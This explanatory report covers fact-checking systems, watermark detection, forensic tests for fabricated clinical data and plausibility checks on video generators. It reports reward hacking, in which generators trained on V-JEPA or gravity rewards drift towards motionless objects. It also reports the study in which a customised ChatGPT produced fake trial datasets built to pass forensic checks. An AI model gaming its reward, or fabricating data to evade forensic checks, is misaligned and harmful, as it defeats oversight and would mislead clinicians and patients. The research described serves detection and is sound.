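HUMANE, from Soongsil University in Seoul, first repaired the collection of web pages. Jung, Yoon and Park (2026), in *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*, found that many entries were empty or held only menus and cookie notices. They fetched those pages again with an automated browser, which added about a quarter more text to search per test claim. The system then picks the 100 passages closest in meaning to the claim, and a second model reduces them to ten. It does the same for pages found by reverse image search.

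Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse what this turns up. One reads the text about the claim, another reads the text about the image, and the third compares the text and pictures. The model then writes 20 questions with answers, five at a time, so that later questions can build on earlier answers. It chooses the ten most relevant question-answer pairs and gives a verdict. These steps take eight model calls per claim.

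The choice of model affected the score most in tests on the development set. The system scored 0.554 with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.634 with Pro, and 0.272 with the smallest open model the team tried. With Flash, removing the three analyses lowered the score to 0.516, and going back to the original web pages lowered it to 0.538.

ADA-AGGR's system used a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and a search tool that handles images as well as text. It barely used questions and answers, and the team found that dropping them saved a lot of computing time with little loss. It finished three claims behind HUMANE. When Jung and colleagues evaluated their own system five times, the score varied by much more than this gap, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

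The third-placed system is much simpler. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, send OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a single query per claim. The query contains the claim and its images, up to seven passages from the web text, and up to nine pages per image found with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. The model returns its questions, answers, verdict and justification together. The query costs $0.013 on average and the image search about $0.003. Fetching the pages can cost more than both, but free software can do it.

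The design depends heavily on what the image search returns. Google Lens often found nothing for older claims or for graphic images, and many of its results were Facebook and Instagram posts that the program couldn't open. Presentation also affected the system's score, which fell from 0.39 to 0.31 on the development set when each answer was submitted without its question.

### When most of the claims are false

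Of the test claims, 78.1% are false, 13.9% are true, 6.0% lack enough evidence and 2.0% have conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. This mix reflects what fact-checkers choose to write about and differs greatly from that of an ordinary news feed. Ullrich and Drchal warn that accuracy on such claims is a problematic guide to how a system would perform in real use.

The scores don't give a false-positive rate either. HUMANE's system got 65% of the 49 true claims right, or about 32, but the rate is unknown because the system may have given the other 17 the wrong verdict, or the right verdict with weak evidence. If it wrongly refuted only three of the 49 and correctly refuted 90% of the false claims, about 23% of its refutations would be right on a feed where 2% of the claims were false. Like PIVOT, such a system is better suited to posts that someone already doubts.

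The systems did worst on claims where the correct verdict was "not enough evidence". Of the 21 such claims in the test set, HUMANE's system got none right, ADA-AGGR's got one and AIC CTU's got three. The baseline did best, with four. The evidence threshold may explain some of these failures, and 21 claims is a small sample, but "not enough evidence" is the verdict a checker most needs when an event is new.

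Memory could also have inflated the scores, because a model's training data may have included a claim or even its fact-check. Cao and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 22 test claims published after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. HUMANE's system got 16 of these right (73%), compared with 53% of the older ones. Most of the other teams also did better on the newer claims, which suggests that memory wasn't the main reason for their scores. The organisers attribute the better results to evidence about recent events being easier to find.

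### How fact-checkers settled the claims

The dataset also records which methods settled each claim. One claim can involve several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Method | Training claims, up to May 2023 | Test claims, July 2023 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| Reverse image search | 50.2% | 67.3% |
| Finding the source of the media | 26.4% | 26.4% |
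| Image analysis | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Consultation | 30.0% | 16.8% |

Image analysis is the only method in the table that relies on what the picture shows, and it was used for about 75 of the 352 test claims. Only some of those uses were plausibility checks, since image analysis can also mean reading a street sign or recognising a building. The test claims involved at least 2.2 methods each on average, so image analysis was often used alongside other evidence.

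One reason is that many of the pictures are real, like the old storm footage relabelled as Melissa. Checking the place and time might sometimes catch the false caption, but reverse image search can find the original and show readers what the picture depicts. Scoring the caption for common sense without sources, as Vera does, would help even less.

The record may understate how useful plausibility checks are, because it lists only what went into the published case, not what first made someone suspicious. A fact-checker may notice an odd shadow, search for the picture and publish only the result of the search. If so, plausibility checks could still help decide which posts to look at first, though the dataset contains no evidence of how often fact-checkers work this way.

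Fact-checkers' mix of methods has probably changed since March 2025. *What's the harm?* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks. Reverse image search can find other posts of a generated image but no genuine original, so fact-checkers need other evidence. The older methods should work as well as before on the rest of the content.

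### Tools in a newsroom

Journalists already have many of these methods in one place. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the Verification Assistant. It is part of the Verification Plugin, a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. A user pastes in a link, and the tool extracts the page's text, images, videos and links.

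The Assistant first compares the text and images with databases of claims that fact-checkers have already debunked. It then warns the user if the website or social media account is on a list of unreliable sources. Classifiers mark opinionated sentences and text that a machine may have written. For each image, the Assistant recommends tools such as a magnifier, a metadata reader, an AI-image detector, a program that estimates where the picture was taken, and a reader for C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin and edits.

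A journalist can use the magnifier and the location estimate to judge whether a scene is possible, much as the meteorologists did with the birds over Hurricane Melissa. None of these tools assesses this automatically, and the Assistant gives no overall verdict of real or fake.

The tool's evaluation mostly measured whether people liked it. At a fact-checkers' conference, 72 participants rated it 3.56 out of 5 on average, and most already used it often or very often. The survey didn't measure whether the tool helped people reach more correct verdicts.

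### What a watermark can settle

For the picture of the veiled agent, Lead Stories had strong evidence that the AVerImaTeC systems wouldn't have found on any web page. It ran the file through OpenAI's verification tool, which detected a SynthID watermark, indicating that the picture came from OpenAI's image generator. Google developed this watermark, and other companies have begun to use it. Hive's artefact detector also rated the picture 99.2% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories published its check on 2 December, two days after the post.

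The watermark is the better evidence. Artefact detectors often disagree, and when NewsGuard ran 45 images through five of them, they disagreed on 35. A watermark also helps when nothing in the scene looks odd. In July 2026 a fake photograph showed the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, which was plausible because he is in his eighties. According to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it.

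Full Fact's *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP’s social media accounts is ‘fictional’* points out that the watermark could also come from a minor edit to a real photograph, such as brightening it. The article also notes blurry lettering on wheelie bins and uniforms, and a front door with odd proportions. These clues gave evidence that the watermark couldn't, because a brightened photograph would still show a door with normal proportions.

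The tools that read watermarks can also fail. On 21 October 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The posters' word isn't proof, and someone may have edited a picture without telling them. But a wrong label on a genuine photograph gives a politician's opponents a reason to dismiss it. Five images are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

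Other errors came from putting the detector inside a chatbot. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when he uploaded several files in one chat, Google's Gemini repeated the first file's result for all of them. If he uploaded a real photograph first, Gemini didn't flag a generated video that followed. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed this. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about the same doctored White House photograph more than once and got conflicting answers. The later answer didn't mention SynthID, though the reporters had asked for it by name.

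Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that Gemini checks for the hidden watermark and also uses its own reasoning. A reply can therefore combine the watermark result, which is usually strong evidence, with a language model's impression of the picture, which is much weaker evidence. Someone who reads only the final answer may not know which of the two it is based on.

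Gemini also detects only marks added by Google's own tools, so it would have missed the one in the veiled agent's picture. Someone who wants to avoid detection can use a generator that adds no mark.

### New, local and unrecorded events

Evidence retrieval works very well when the evidence already exists. One crowd picture circulated as a photograph of a Unite the Kingdom march in Britain, and some people said it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil instead. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* ruled out both, because the picture was older than either event. A picture can't show something that hasn't happened yet, but someone has to find the earlier copy before a fact-checker can apply that rule.

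If the picture is new, a search will find no earlier copy whether it is genuine or generated that morning. The remaining evidence is whether anyone else reported the event. Finding no reports multiplies the odds of fabrication by

(1 − a) / (1 − g),

where g is the chance that a genuine event of this kind would have a report by now, and a is the chance that an invented one would appear to have one. These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the event.

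| Claimed event | g | a | Finding nothing multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in a large city, a day later | 99% | 5% | 95 |
| The same explosion, ten minutes later | 20% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Burst water pipe in a village, a day later | 5% | 1% | 1.04 |

In the first row, a lack of reports is far stronger evidence than a flag from Vera or PIVOT, but in the other two rows it is almost worthless. A plausibility check doesn't depend on reports, since birds 160 m wide are impossible whether or not anyone has reported the storm. But it works only if the picture shows something impossible, and a burst pipe in a village is possible.

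Someone who knows how retrieval works can take advantage of this by generating a new picture instead of reusing an old one, and setting it somewhere too small to have a newspaper. They can also publish a supporting page before making the claim. The rule that evidence must predate the claim, which is meant to stop later fact-checks from leaking the answer, wouldn't exclude such a page. A system that retrieved the travel company's article about Weldborough Hot Springs could have cited it as evidence that the springs exist, even though the article wasn't meant to deceive anyone.

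Even good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online. Some gave wrong answers before Full Fact had published its checks, when there was less to find, and some still did afterwards. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that the AI summaries above the search results got at least ten misleading clips wrong. Someone checking a clip could be misinformed if they read only the summary.

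Some claims can't be checked by searching the web. If a cyclist handed in a wallet at a Leeds library, there would probably be no record of it online. A person could phone the library, but a system that reads only web pages should answer "not enough evidence", the verdict that HUMANE's system never got right in the test.

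## Fabricated medical data, before and after the maker knew the checks

Clinical trials are hard to verify because patients' records are private. Outsiders usually see only the published paper and sometimes a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. But the values in a spreadsheet should be consistent with one another, so a checker can find faults without any outside record.

Invented trials can influence treatment, because doctors rely on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 1,330 retracted trials in 4,095 meta-analyses. The retracted trials changed whether the pooled result was statistically significant in 16% of the meta-analyses. Journals retract papers for honest errors as well as fraud, and take about 34 months on average to do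 so.

### Checking a dataset against itself

The simplest checks test whether columns agree. A patient born on 3 May 1960 who visits the clinic on 2 March 2023 is 62, but a generator that only subtracts the years will write 63. A genuine dataset would fail this check only if someone entered or calculated a figure wrongly.

Checkers can also compare visit dates with the calendar. If the dates were drawn at random, about 29 of every 100 visits would fall on a weekend, while an eye clinic that sees patients by appointment would have few or no weekend visits. This check works only for planned visits, because emergency surgery also happens at weekends.

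Another check compares patients' names with their recorded sex. One mismatch could be a clerical error or a name that both sexes use, but a dozen are hard to explain. This check works on few datasets, however, because researchers normally remove names before they share trial data.

Checks on digit patterns need more care. The best-known rule, Benford's law, gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit a as log₁₀(1 + 1/a), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, explain that it works for data that span several orders of magnitude but not for data that follow a bell curve, so it is a poor test of ages or eye pressures. Last digits are more useful, because in precise measurements each digit from 0 to 9 should appear last about equally often. Genuine data can still fail this test, since staff often round weights to the nearest kilogram.

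The way measurements vary together is probably the hardest property to fake. If a generator fills each column separately, the correlations between columns come out near zero. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and an r of 0.1 means that one measurement accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other. If the true correlation between two measurements is 0.5, fewer than one in 100,000 samples of 100 genuine patients would show an r below 0.1.

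The checker needs earlier studies of the same condition to know which correlations to expect, and those studies may not exist. If a trial runs at several hospitals, software can instead compare each site's data with the others', but this isn't possible for a trial at one hospital.

### The GRIM test

Most papers come without their data, so some checks use only the published figures. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the best known of these, which checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible.

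Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number and a paper gives the mean as 3.47. The total of the answers must be a whole number, S, and the mean is S/20. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers gives 3.47. In general, a mean M reported to two decimal places, from N answers, is possible only if there is a whole number in the range

(M − 0.005)N ≤ S < (M + 0.005)N.

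Here the range runs from 69.3 to 69.5 and contains no whole number.

The result depends on knowing exactly what the authors averaged. The same mean of 3.47 is possible in each of the other cases below.

| What the authors averaged | Range for the total | Whole number in the range | Is 3.47 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, one question | 69.3 to 69.5 | none | No |
| 19 people, because one skipped the question | 65.8 to 66.0 | 66 | Yes |
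| 20 people, three questions each | 207.9 to 208.5 | 208 | Yes |
| 100 people, one question | 346.5 to 347.5 | 347 | Yes |

The third row resembles a real dispute. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes how a critic applied the test to experiments on whether men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal and found several means that looked impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. Age causes similar errors when researchers record it in decimals.

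The last row shows why the test stops working in larger samples. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so the test catches about 80% of means that are wrong at random. With 75 answers it catches about 25%, and with 100 or more it catches essentially none. Checking several means from the same paper can partly make up for this. Brown and Heathers calculate that if a paper with 75 participants had six mistyped means, all six would pass only 17.8% of the time.

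They tried the test on 260 psychology papers and could apply it to 71 (27%). Of those, 36 had at least one impossible mean. The pair asked for the data behind 21 papers and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

GRIM did very well as a test for reporting errors, but failing it is much weaker evidence of fabrication, since half of an ordinary sample of papers failed. If nearly all of those papers were honest, a failure can't do much more than double the odds of fabrication, even if every fabricated paper fails. Repeated failures are more serious. Critics who applied GRIM and related tests to four papers about pizza from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab found about 150 inconsistencies and impossible values, and journals eventually retracted 15 of the lab's studies.

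One of the related tests, SPRITE, reconstructs sets of answers that would produce a paper's reported mean and spread. For another study from the same lab, it suggested that some children aged three to five had eaten at least 46 carrots. That is arithmetically possible, but anyone who knows how much young children eat would reject it.

GRIM works against someone who makes up the means directly. Mo and colleagues point out that someone who invents a row for every patient and has a computer calculate the means will pass GRIM without having heard of it. Language models made this much easier because they can produce all the rows.

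### Wjst's reply to the first experiment

In November 2023 the ophthalmologist Andrea Taloni and two colleagues published an experiment in which they used GPT-4 to generate a fake dataset comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. Taloni told Medical Device Network that the idea came from seeing how well AI could write whole manuscripts. A *Nature* news article on the work included a warning that it would now be very easy to fake data on nonexistent patients.

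Matthias Wjst, a German allergy researcher, called that article largely misleading. He got the dataset from Taloni's team and examined it in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* (2023), a post on his blog, Science Surf. With what he called a "quick & dirty" script, he found seven flaws:

- no values were missing, although real trials nearly always have gaps;
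- some IDs appeared twice;
- names didn't match the recorded sex;
- the ages had an odd distribution, with many patients aged exactly 17;
- the surgery dates were unevenly spread and included weekends;
- the scores for corrected vision took only five different values;
- the second and third digits of two measurements were not evenly distributed.

Wjst concluded that a credible dataset is much harder to make than the news suggested. The evidence supports this for GPT-4 in 2023, used without much forensic advice. But he knew the data were fake before he looked, and he had no genuine trial to compare them with, though he said one would have been very helpful. Without one, nobody can tell how many genuine datasets his script would also have flagged.

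He also disagreed with others about what real data look like. He did not expect a strong correlation between patients' vision before and after surgery, so he would not have counted a weak one as a flaw.

### The same checks, twice

Taloni's team, joined by Wjst, then tested what happens when the maker has seen the checks. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, *JAMA Ophthalmology*, 2025) describes the experiment. The team invented three clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for these studies. They ran 304 tests, about 25 on each dataset, looking for the kinds of flaw described above and for clinically unrealistic records.

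The team then used the results of the first round to customise a version of ChatGPT that would produce 12 more datasets designed to avoid the checks. The team repeated the analysis, again with 304 tests.

| | Without the checks in view | With the checks in view |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12 | 12 |
| Tests | 304 | 304 |
| Signs of fabrication | 103 (33.9%) | 14 (4.6%) |
| Average signs per dataset | 8.6 | 1.2 |

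The first 12 datasets had 12 mismatches between names and sex and 12 cases of first visits at weekends, so every dataset probably had both flaws. They also had 9 errors in calculating age, 12 very weak correlations (r below 0.1) and 7 cases of repetitive last digits. In the second batch, the number of signs of fabrication fell by 86%, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had problems, such as suspiciously shaped distributions.

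Both batches came from the same company's chatbot, for the same fictional trials, and faced the same checks. The main difference was that the second batch was made with knowledge of the checks. The comparison therefore helps show how the checks perform against a faker who adapts to them rather than a careless one, which the tests of PIVOT and of eBird's filters didn't measure.

Some of the drop could come from the customised version's detailed instructions, which may have improved the data in ways unrelated to avoiding the checks. This matters little in practice, because a real forger would use detailed instructions too.

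### What 14 signs are worth

The counts cover only invented datasets, so they don't give a false-positive rate. Suppose that each of the 25 tests wrongly flags 5% of genuine datasets, a common setting for statistical tests, and that the tests are independent. Genuine datasets would then fail 5% of tests, and about 28% of them would pass every one. The second batch failed 4.6% of tests, and a third of its datasets passed. Under those assumptions, the checks could not distinguish the second batch from genuine data.

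A more lenient reviewer could flag only datasets with four or more signs. On the same assumptions, this would flag about 3% of genuine datasets. It would probably catch most of the first batch, which averaged 8.6 signs, but at most three of the second batch, because those 12 datasets had only 14 signs in total.

The true false-positive rates are probably lower for some tests, since real clinics rarely get their patients' ages wrong. A single sign of fabrication from one of those tests would still be worth following up. Confirming this would require running the same 25 or so tests on a set of real trials.

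The sample is also small. The team estimated the drop at 29.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.5 to 35.1. The interval is narrow because there were many tests, but tests on the same dataset aren't independent, and each batch had only 12 datasets. Four of the 12 datasets in the second batch passed, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

All the datasets came from one family of models, in November 2024. Newer models are much better at writing and running code, so their first attempts may contain fewer slips, such as wrong ages, even without help. The study also didn't measure how well the second batch would do against checks that its makers hadn't planned for. Wjst's 2023 list suggests that an expert new to a dataset might look for other things. Forgers can prepare only for the checks they can predict, although someone with access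 to the checking software could optimise a generator against it.

### Wjst after 2025

Wjst co-authored the 2025 paper, which concludes that a sufficiently sophisticated customised chatbot can produce datasets that pass forensic analysis. He repeated that conclusion in his blog post *Fighting AI with AI* without mentioning his earlier argument.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The first batch supports what he said in 2023, because an ordinary request to a newer model still produced datasets full of obvious flaws. The second batch shows that people with forensic knowledge can overcome the difficulty. They also need to do most of the work only once, because anyone could use a customised chatbot after the experts had set it up. Credible data may still be hard to design, but that no longer protects journals much if the data are easy to copy.

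He still does data forensics. In November 2025 he examined a real trial just published in *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The trial, from Shiraz in Iran, reported that stem cells lowered the risk of heart failure after a heart attack. It had 396 patients, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Stem cell therapy is associated with a lower risk of heart failure* (2025), and its authors had published their dataset with it. Nick Brown, one of the inventors of GRIM, noticed that 14 blood measurements were nearly always identical in records 101 rows apart.

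Chance can't plausibly explain patients matching on all 14 measurements. If two patients had a 10% chance of matching on each measurement, and the measurements were independent, about one pair in 100 trillion would match on all 14. A trial of 396 patients has only about 78,000 pairs. Real blood measurements are correlated, which makes such matches more likely, but not nearly likely enough to explain them.

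Brown had spotted the interval of 101 himself. In *Is there a data agnostic method to find repetitive data in clinical trials?* (2025), Wjst asked how a program could find such repeats without knowing the interval. Several standard methods gave unclear answers, with extra peaks at intervals such as 87 and 122. The simplest method worked best. It joined each patient's values into one string, looked for strings that occurred more than once and measured how many rows apart they were. Only the gap of 101 rows stood out.

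*The BMJ* published an expression of concern on 12 November 2025 and retracted the paper on 31 March 2026. BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial* lists other problems, including patients outside the age limits and a discrepancy in the number enrolled. The repeats show that something was badly wrong with the file, but they don't show how it happened and are not evidence that AI was involved. Crone and Green warn that an anomaly alone is never enough to conclude that someone committed misconduct.

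This check worked partly because the authors had shared their data. It would probably fail against a language model that makes up new values for every patient, since there would be no copied rows to find.

### Safeguards outside the data

Mo and colleagues report that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and judged that 26% contained fabricated data. If that rate is right, and a check catches 60% of fabricated trials and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, about 68% of the trials it flags would be fabricated. But the 26% comes from the editors' own examination of the data, so it includes any mistakes they made.

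Investigators can also look for records of the trial, a form of evidence retrieval that doesn't depend on whether the numbers look real. In his 2023 post, Wjst observed that an invented trial would have no entry in a public register, no written procedures and no backup of the data. Ethics committees keep records of the trials they approve.

A recent review of trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors promoted for COVID-19, included trials only after checking, among other things, whether they had been registered in advance and approved by an ethics committee. In the first update, the reviewers excluded more than 40% of the candidates. They also judged whether the results were plausible, so the checks of records may not account for all the exclusions. Registration is a fairly weak safeguard against a patient forger, who can register a trial and never carry it out.

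Access to the original patient records is much stronger. Suppose an inspector picks 20 patients at random and asks the hospital for their files. If the whole dataset is invented, the first request should expose it. If 10% of the patients are invented, the chance that at least one of them is among the 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%,

and if 5% are, it is 64%. Knowing the statistical checks doesn't help the forger here, as long as they can't predict which patients the inspector will pick. The inspector also has to compare the values in each file with the spreadsheet, because a forger may take real patients and change only their results.

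Such inspections are expensive, and privacy rules limit who may carry them out, so a journal is unlikely to request one for every submission. They also rely on the hospital being honest, because staff who took part in the fraud could invent the files as well. The inspector would then have to contact the patients.

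## When the check is used to improve the generator

Taloni's team customised a chatbot so that its invented patients would pass a known set of checks. Developers of video generators do something similar because they want the objects in their videos to fall, roll and collide as they do in life. They can use any check that returns a score to choose the best of several clips, steer a clip while the generator is producing it, or train the generator on its own best-scoring output. The same check will then flag fewer of the finished videos, even if nobody intends to deceive.

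### Prediction error as surprise

V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, learns by predicting the hidden parts of videos as vectors rather than pixels. An encoder network turns video into vectors, and a predictor network estimates the vectors of the hidden part from those of the visible part. This lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) turned this into a plausibility check. They gave the model the first frames of a clip, had it predict the vectors of the next frames, and measured the distance between the predicted and actual vectors. They call this distance surprise, after experiments in which infants look longer at impossible events. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the surprise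 should be high.

Their test used pairs of clips that were alike except that one showed something impossible. V-JEPA gave the impossible clip the higher surprise score in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, and in 66% and 62% on two others. Guessing would get 50%. On a harder benchmark called IntPhys2, people scored 96.4%. V-JEPA 2, a newer version of the model, scored 57.5%, according to Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*.

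Judging a single clip is harder than comparing two. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere stopped at the platform's height in some versions and kept falling in others. Physically, it can stop only on the platform and keep falling only through the opening. V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher on average for the sphere that stopped in both settings, so a sphere that passed through a solid platform scored as more plausible than one that landed on it.

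With a threshold set on separate scenes, the score flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the sphere landed properly. The published accuracy of 53.9% implies that it also flagged about 77% of the impossible ones, so a flag would multiply the odds that an event was impossible by only 1.1. The test covered one kind of event in simulated video, but it suggests that surprise is a poor detector on its own.

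### Scoring generators against real recordings

Physics-IQ, the benchmark that most of this work tries to improve scores on, instead uses a program to compare generated videos with footage of real events. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as a line of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice from three camera angles, which gave 396 videos of 8 seconds each. A generator gets the first 3 seconds of a video, or just the last frame of them, and has to produce the next 5 seconds.

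Three of its four measures compare where movement occurs in the real and generated videos. The program marks the pixels where something moves in each video, then divides the area marked in both by the area marked in either. If a ball's path covers 100 pixels in each video and the two paths share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. One version ignores timing, one compares the videos frame by frame, and one accounts for how much movement there was at each spot. The fourth measure, E, is the average squared difference between the two videos' pixels.

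Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the benchmark divides each overlap by the overlap between the two real takes. If S, T and W are the three overlaps, the score is

(S/S_real + T/T_real + W/W_real) / 3 − (E − E_real),

which the team multiplies by 100, so that a second real take would score 100. The pixel term hardly matters. In one of the better generators E is about 0.005, compared with 0.002 between real takes, which costs it 0.3 points.

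Physics-IQ compares a generated video with a recording of the same event, so it is not a plausibility check. A generated ball that bounces left when the real one bounced right loses points even if its path is possible. In January 2025 the best of eight models scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, partly because it kept adding cuts and camera movements, although its videos were the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones.

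### Picking the best of sixteen

Even a weak detector can help a developer choose between clips, because clips with lower surprise only need to be somewhat better on average than others made from the same prompt. In October 2025, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal* that they had won a Physics-IQ competition this way. They had the generator MAGI-1 make 16 versions of each clip, steering it towards low surprise, and kept the version with the lowest. The score rose from 56.31 to 62.64 when MAGI-1 got 3 seconds of video as input, and from 30.23 to 36.86 when it got one frame.

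The team then named the method WMReward and tested its parts separately. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, slide a window along the clip and compute

surprise = average over windows of (1 − cos(predicted vectors, actual vectors)).

They use the surprise score in two ways. Best-of-N selection generates N clips and keeps the one with the lowest surprise. Guidance changes a clip while it is being generated. A video generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and at each step guidance calculates which small change would lower the surprise and adjusts the unfinished clip in that direction.

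| Generator and input | Physics-IQ score, one clip | Best of 16 | Best of 16 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM, one frame | 27.76 | 32.90 | 33.44 |
| MAGI-1, one frame | 29.77 | 36.56 | 36.28 |
| Wan 2.2, one frame | 38.26 | 44.39 | n/a |
| Sora 2, one frame | 42.30 | 46.43 | n/a |
| MAGI-1, 3 seconds of video | 55.22 | 60.34 | 62.00 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from selection. Guidance alone changed the scores by at most 0.2 points in either direction, and it made each clip take about five times as long to generate. MAGI-1 takes 266 seconds on eight processors to generate one clip, so 16 clips take 71 minutes without guidance and nearly six hours with it.

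More samples help, but each additional one helps less. On average, the check ranks the best of N random clips above N/(N + 1) of all the clips the generator could produce, which is 80% for four clips and 94% for 16. vLDM's score rose from 27.76 to 31.87 with four clips and only to 32.90 with 16. A larger version of V-JEPA 2 also chose better clips than a smaller one in four matched comparisons, by 0.3 to 3 points. None of these gains required retraining the generator.

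How much the score improves depends heavily on the check. When the team asked Qwen3-VL, a general multimodal model, whether each clip was physically plausible and selected by its answer, the score changed by less than a point. Internò and colleagues used a check that needs much less computation. It turns each frame into a vector with models trained on still images and measures how smoothly the vectors change from frame to frame. Choosing from 16 MAGI-1 clips with this check raised the score from 50.01 to 64.50, while choosing from the same clips with V-JEPA 2 gave 62.29. Choosing by the Physics-IQ score itself, which requires knowing the right answer, gave 72.9, the upper limit for both checks.

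### Repairing a vanishing point

With still images, developers can train a generator directly on a geometric constraint. ControlVP uses London street scenes with known vanishing points. During training, it compares how strongly the edges point towards each vanishing point in the generated picture and in the real one, and penalises the difference.

The finished tool needs a person to find the fault. The user taps the correct vanishing point, then the two ends of the correct outline and the two ends of the faulty one. The program redraws only the strip between the outlines. The share of vanishing points within 3° of the marked position rose from 61.0% to 73.1% in pictures from Stable Diffusion and from 76.0% to 88.6% in pictures from PixArt-α.

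The tool handles only buildings, and its developers didn't test whether a detector would still flag the repaired pictures. An analyst who draws lines along the walls would find fewer faults in them. Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers might still flag them, since those classifiers may rely on patterns of composition that straightening a wall doesn't change.

### Shortcuts to a good score

Selection can only choose among clips that the generator already makes. Training on the score changes the clips the generator makes, which gives it more ways to raise the score without improving the physics. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for image generators as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

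In *PhysForce*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that lets a user push an object or apply wind and shows the result. They trained it first on videos with known forces, most of them simulated. In a second stage, it made six clips from each starting frame, and training reinforced the ones V-JEPA could predict best, with extra weight on the parts of the picture that were changing.

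The team expected still videos to score well because they are very easy to predict. They also expected high scores for movement caused by visual glitches, so they added a filter that discards clips with too little or too much motion, unstable frames or poor picture quality. They compared training with and without the filter on 80 scenes with reference videos.

| Version | Agreement between the push and the motion (1 is perfect) | Overlap with the motion in the reference video |
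|---|---|---|
| Before training on V-JEPA's score | 0.652 | 0.654 |
| After training, no filter | 0.536 | 0.634 |
| After training, with the filter | 0.697 | 0.727 |

Without the filter, training on the plausibility check made the generator worse. The filter relies on VBench, another public set of automatic scores, so a generator trained for much longer than the 55 steps used here might learn to stay just inside the filter's limits.

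*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports the same effect from a reward based on a simple law of motion. The generator received the reward when the acceleration of a falling object stayed constant. An object that doesn't move has a constant acceleration of zero, and the generator drifted towards motionless objects. The average speed in its videos fell to a third of its earlier value, and some objects disappeared. This version still scored best of the three tested on the measure of vertical motion that the reward used. A second reward, for conserving mass, limited the damage, but the average speed still fell by 30%.

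Static videos score well on some versions of the check but not on others. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that a V-JEPA reward gives static videos higher scores, and its developers subtract a penalty to counter this. When Hristov and colleagues replaced real clips with a single repeated frame, however, the error went up. They used a version of the score in which the frames to be predicted could influence the prediction, which may explain the difference. They also found that darkening a whole clip or shifting its colours lowered the error slightly. Neither change has anything to do with physics, so developers have to look for such shortcuts in their own version of a check.

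A check can also miss errors when it examines only part of the content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of generated 3D objects that have several front faces. The scoring model scores one flat view at a time, so a figure with a face on every side looks right from each direction.

### Whether gains carry over to other checks

If a generator has only learned to satisfy one check, its scores on other checks shouldn't improve. Physics-IQ is a fair test of this for WMReward, which selects clips by surprise and never uses the real recordings. WMReward raised Physics-IQ scores by 4 to 7 points. Still clips can't explain the gains, because they have no overlap with the real motion and score about zero.

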